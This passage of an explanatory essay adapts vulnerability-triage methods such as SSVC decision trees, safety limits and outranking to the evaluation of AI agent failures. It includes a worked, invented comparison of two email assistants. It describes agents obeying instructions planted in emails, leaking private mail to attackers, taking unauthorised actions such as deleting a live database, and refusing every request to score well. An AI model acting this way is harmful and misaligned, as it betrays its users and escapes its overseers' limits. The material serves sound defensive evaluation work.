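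Considering context can reverse the priority of two flaws. In an early trial of SSVC, analysts considered a flaw that let an attacker command an insulin pump to deliver a dose. The flaw had a medium CVSS score of 5.3, but the analysts' most common answers led to a fix ahead of schedule. A flaw in a company's finance software scored 8.8, but their answers led to an ordinary scheduled fix.

Organisations can change the actions in the last three columns to suit their appetite for risk. Spring and colleagues ask them not to change the definitions of the answers, so that two teams that disagree can find the row where they differ.

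### Objections to SSVC

A decision tree contains trade-offs just as a formula does. CISA's mission and well-being answer, for example, is the worse of two ratings, which is a worst-value rule. Any formula with a limited set of answers can be written as a tree, and Spring and colleagues print part of the CVSS formula that way. The advantage of CISA's tree is that it is small enough for a committee to debate its 36 rows one at a time, whereas the full CVSS tree would have 2,592.

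People may also answer the same questions differently. In the trial, six analysts, five of whom had co-written SSVC, assessed nine flaws from identical fact sheets. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance, they scored 0.81 on exploitation and 0.68 on technical impact, but only 0.15 on the effect on an organisation's mission and 0.12 on safety. Agreement on the final action for organisations that install software was 0.30. The SSVC team then clarified the definitions but did not repeat the test. The low agreement on mission and safety is worrying because SSVC's main advantage over CVSS is that it considers such consequences.

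Another objection is that SSVC marks too many flaws as urgent. Koscinski and colleagues rated 600 Microsoft flaws three times, assuming every affected system was of low, then medium, then high importance. More than half of the flaws fell in the top three groups at both low and high importance, compared with 37 at medium importance.

The low-importance result comes from how the researchers counted. CISA's tree allows only Attend and Track for such systems, and the researchers skipped empty groups, so their "top three" included every flaw that could wait for an ordinary update. The objection is fairer at high importance, where 279 flaws came out as Attend or Act, though only 13 of them were Act. *Do We Need Yet Another Vulnerability Scoring System?*, a blog post by the security company Bitsight, also treats every system as essential, and reports 0.52% of flaws in Act and 21.9% in Attend. An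 organisation that calls all its systems essential can't use importance to separate its flaws, though that answer would separate them best.

On the reconstructed Ukrainian power network, SSVC had the opposite problem. Hellsten and colleagues found that it put nearly every record in Track, with only 2 in Act and 27 in Attend. They point out that SSVC separates these flaws much less finely than the numerical scores do. But a team that only needs to know which flaws can't wait gets a manageable list of 29. The researchers did not test whether these were the right flaws to prioritize.

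### A tree for AI failures

The same approach could work for AI failures, with different questions. The tree below is only an illustration. Nobody has tested it, and an organisation would have to choose its own actions. An evaluator would apply it to one failure in one deployment, using four questions:

- **Evidence.** Has a proper search found no sign of the failure, have tests produced it, or has it happened in use?
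- **Safeguards.** Have the safeguards stopped this failure in a test since the last change or incident?
- **Harm.** Can the organisation undo the damage?
- **Reach.** Can the agent affect only its user's own work (narrow), or also other people, their data or live systems (wide)?

| Evidence | Safeguards passed a test | Reversible, narrow | Reversible, wide | Irreversible, narrow | Irreversible, wide |
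|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None found | Yes | Keep | Keep | Keep | Keep |
| None found | No | Keep | Keep | Fix | Restrict |
| Seen in tests | Yes | Keep | Fix | Fix | Fix |
| Seen in tests | No | Fix | Fix | Restrict | Restrict |
| Happened in use | Yes | Fix | Fix | Restrict | Restrict |
| Happened in use | No | Fix | Restrict | Withdraw | Withdraw |

"Keep" means running the agent as it is, and "fix" means repairing it at the next release. "Restrict" means immediately removing the access that makes the failure dangerous, and "withdraw" means switching the agent off.

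Suppose a coding agent has deleted a live database and nobody has tested a safeguard against a repeat. The action is Withdraw if the data are permanently lost and Restrict if the company can restore them from a backup. The company can find out which applies in an afternoon by trying the backup, but it might argue for months about how much weight to give unauthorised actions in a risk score.

The tree works badly for bias. A rejected applicant can't get a lost interview back, so a skewed shortlist is an irreversible harm to other people. If it has happened in use and nobody has tested a safeguard, the action is Withdraw, whether the gap between groups is one percentage point or thirty. Many AI tests produce rates, and a tree with only qualitative answers can't use them. CERT/CC's argument for avoiding numbers is therefore weaker here than for software flaws. An organisation could partly solve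 the problem by applying the tree only when the gap reaches a set minimum.

Some of the trade-offs are also debatable. Restrict applies both to an agent that has never failed but could do irreversible harm to many people with no tested safeguard, and to an agent that has already done irreversible harm on a small scale but whose safeguards have since passed a test. A reader who thinks these cases deserve different responses can change one cell without affecting the other 23, whereas changing a weight in a formula would affect the score of almost every failure.

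### A separate limit for each risk

Frontier safety frameworks, which are AI developers' policies for managing catastrophic risks, usually set a separate limit for each kind of risk in release decisions. If a model would help too much with biological weapons, weak hacking ability doesn't offset that.

The European Union has built this approach into a code that developers can sign to help show that they comply with its AI Act. The European Commission says the safety chapter is relevant only to the few companies with the most advanced models. Under the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (Samwald, Bengio, Schaake and colleagues, 2025), each company writes a framework that defines tiers of risk, specifies which risks are acceptable, and describes the safeguards each tier requires. The company must also estimate when its models will exceed the highest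 tier they have reached. Before putting a model on the market, the company analyses each risk and decides whether it is acceptable. If it isn't, the company must add safeguards and assess the risks again.

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that companies choose for themselves how much risk to accept, but argues that setting the criteria in advance at least stops them from adjusting their tolerance just before a release. This protection is limited because the code lets a company update its framework as long as it records how and why. Stelling and colleagues found that some companies had weakened their commitments without a clear justification. Many also used phrases such as "may consider" for major steps like pausing development. Several measured risk relative to their competitors, so if all of them became less careful together, none would exceed its limit.

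Limits also give little guidance about models that pass. If the limit for hijacking is a 5% attack success rate, models with rates of 0.1% and 4.9% both pass, and the limit gives no reason to prefer the safer one. Limits don't help an engineer choose which of several acceptable risks to reduce first. A model just inside every limit can still be a poor choice for a buyer that couldn't cope with two failures at once.

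### Comparing models without fixed weights

A model *dominates* another if it does at least as well on every test and better on at least one. The buyer can then choose it without setting any weights, and can check for dominance in the original units. But dominance becomes rare as tests are added. If models' results on different tests were unrelated and never tied, one model would dominate the other in 1 of 8 pairs with four tests, but in only 1 of 512 with ten.

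When neither model dominates, the evaluator can report how the ranking depends on the weights. Model A has the better average rating as long as hijacking gets less than a third of the weight. A buyer who is sure that hijacking deserves between 40% and 60% can choose B without picking an exact weight. A buyer whose range is 25% to 50% has to decide whether hijacking deserves more or less than a third, but doesn't need to decide how to divide the rest.

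Some evaluators also report the share of all possible weights under which each model wins. If every division of the weight among the four failure types is equally likely, A wins in 70% of cases. That share depends on how the evaluator has divided up the tests: splitting the hijacking test in two, with the same ratings on both halves, cuts it to 41%. Treating all weights as equally likely is therefore a choice too, and it is more useful to consider the range of weights that a particular buyer would defend.

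ELECTRE, a family of methods that the French researcher Bernard Roy began in the 1960s, compares options by something like a vote with a veto. In a simple version, one model *outranks* another if it meets two conditions:

1. The failure types on which it is at least as good carry enough of the total weight, say 70%.
2. It is not worse by more than a set amount, the veto threshold, on any failure type.

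With equal weights, A is better than B on failure types that carry 75% of the weight, so it meets the first condition. Suppose attackers hijack A in 8% of attempts and B in 2%, and the veto threshold for hijacking is five percentage points. A is six points worse, so it does not outrank B. B doesn't outrank A either, because it is better only on hijacking, which has 25% of the weight.

The company still has to buy one of them, but it now knows the choice depends on whether it can tolerate six extra successful attacks in a hundred. With a veto threshold of ten points, A would outrank B, so the threshold needs as much justification as any weight. ELECTRE also has some of the weaknesses of majority voting. Below the veto threshold, a tiny advantage counts as much as a large one. With four models and four equally weighted tests, each model can outrank the next in a circle, because each beats the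 next on three of the four tests.

### Uncertain, missing and undefined results

Every measured rate should come with the number of attempts and an interval that shows how far chance could have moved it. But the interval covers only chance. DeepSeek-V4-Pro had an unsafe outcome in 7.2% of *AgentCanary*'s 181 tasks with instructions planted in outside material (95% interval about 4% to 12%). When the planted instructions used a different template, the rate was 39.2%. A reader who saw only the interval would have badly underestimated the danger, so the report also needs to describe the attack.

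A report should also say who or what judged the results. In *AgentCanary*, Claude Opus 4.6 scored every run, including its own, and came first with 83.9 out of 100. The researchers chose it as the judge because it agreed best with human judgements in a small pilot. The result may well be right, but readers need this information to assess it.

Some results are missing because a measure doesn't apply to the task. *AgentCanary* normally gives 60% of the weight to the safety of the outcome, 20% to the agent's awareness of the threat and 20% to the agent's usefulness. A part that isn't defined for a task gets zero weight, and the others share the total. When a user directly asks for something harmful, there is no legitimate work to complete, so safety gets 70% and awareness 30%. When a failure arises from the agent itself, only safety counts.

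This is better than awarding an arbitrary 0 or 100 for something nobody could measure, but the rule has two problems:

- **Some of the missing parts could have been measured.** The 55 tasks on failures that arise from the agent itself begin with a legitimate but unclear request. Dropping awareness makes sense there, but usefulness still matters. An agent that refused all 55 requests would do no harm and could apparently get full marks.
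- **Scores on different kinds of task stop being comparable.** Claude Sonnet 4.5 got 96.1 for safety, 13.2 for awareness and 88.3 for usefulness on one set of planted instructions, which gives 78.0 overall. The same safety result on a task with no attacker would score 96.1.

*AgentCanary* publishes the separate scores beside the overall one, so a reader can see that Sonnet usually avoided harm without recognising the attack.

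Giving zero weight to a test that nobody ran would be a serious mistake. If an evaluator skipped the hijacking test for models A and B, A would average 1.0 and B 2.0, and A would look close to perfect. A report should therefore distinguish "not applicable", "not tested" and "tested, no failures found". An evaluator who still wants an average can calculate it twice, using the best and then the worst possible rating for the missing test. A's average would then lie between 1.0 and 2.0 and B's between 1.75 and 2.75. These ranges overlap, so the missing results could change which model ranks better.

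Decision trees can still be used when some answers are missing. CISA's tree has no "unknown" option, and its analysts choose the most reasonable assumption from past events. Spring and colleagues recommend listing every answer that is still possible, which shows whether the missing answer would change the action. For example, if there is no sign of exploitation, the attack can't be automated and the attacker would gain only partial control, the action is Track however important the system is, so analysts don't need to find out its importance. If the attack is active and gives total control, the action is Track, Attend or Act, depending on the system's importance, which is then well worth finding out.

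### A one-page report on models A and B

An evaluator might report on the two models as follows for a company that wants an email assistant. The results are invented, and the brackets contain 95% intervals.

| Failure type | Test | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias | Gap between two ethnic groups in the share of emails marked urgent, 10,000 emails from each | 1.0 points (−0.3 to 2.3) | 3.0 points (1.7 to 4.3) |
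| Leakage | Private data revealed in answer to 2,000 probing questions | 0.1% (0.03% to 0.36%) | 0.5% (0.27% to 0.92%) |
| Hijacking | Planted instructions obeyed in 1,000 emails | 8.0% (6.5% to 9.8%) | 2.0% (1.3% to 3.1%) |
| Unauthorised action | Actions beyond the user's request, per 1,000 tasks, in 2,000 tasks | 2 (0.8 to 5.1) | 6 (3.4 to 10.5) |

| Item | Finding |
|---|---|
| Recommended action | Buy B. Let it draft replies but not send them. Do not connect A to incoming email. |
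| Limit crossed | The company requires the upper end of the hijacking interval to be below 5%. A fails and B passes. |
| Links | 30 of A's 80 successful hijacks, and 6 of B's 20, also sent private email to the attacker. The leakage test does not count these. |
| Not tested | Instructions hidden in attachments, emails in languages other than English, and attackers who try repeatedly |
| Effect of weights | On ratings from 1 to 5, A has the better average if hijacking gets less than a third of the weight, and B if it gets more. |
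| Next review | When the filter on B's outgoing email has passed a test, or after any hijacking in use |

The links change how a reader should interpret the leakage results. A leaks less than B when answering ordinary questions, but under attack it sent out private email 30 times in 1,000, against 6 for B. A's advantage on unauthorised actions is uncertain because the two intervals overlap. An average of ratings would have counted both leakage and unauthorised actions as clear wins for A.

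The illustrative tree leads to B's restriction because hijacking has occurred in tests, a sent email can't be taken back, the agent can write to outsiders, and nobody has tested the filter. Once the filter passes a test, the action becomes "fix at next release", and B can start sending email.

The firm that wants to summarise its own archive could use the same hijacking results, but it would need a different limit and recommendation, and probably a different test of bias. For the public, one sentence might be enough: "Model A obeyed 80 of 1,000 emails containing an attacker's instructions, and model B obeyed 20." Both versions still depend on judgement, because the company chose the 5% limit and somebody decided which tests to run.

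### Evidence that such reports help

There is very little direct evidence that reports like this one lead to better decisions. Spring and colleagues describe their decision trees as hypotheses that need testing. Their trial measured whether analysts agreed but did not measure whether organisations suffered fewer attacks. Most EuroSafeAI users surveyed said the dashboard had prompted them to look at other settings, but nobody checked whether they chose better models as a result.

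In *Less Is More in Presenting Quality Information to Consumers* (2007), a study of hospital ratings, Ellen Peters and colleagues found that people often understood comparisons better and made better choices when they saw less information, especially if they were not confident with numbers. A long profile could therefore lead to worse decisions than a simple score. This is a good reason to put the recommended action first and keep the report to a page, but it doesn't show that the simple score should be an average.

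Researchers could test this idea by asking several hundred purchasing managers to choose an email assistant. Some would see only the averages of 2.0 and 2.25, some the table of separate results, and some the full page without its recommendation. If the managers who saw the full page chose B no more often than those who saw the averages, the extra work of preparing the page would be hard to justify.
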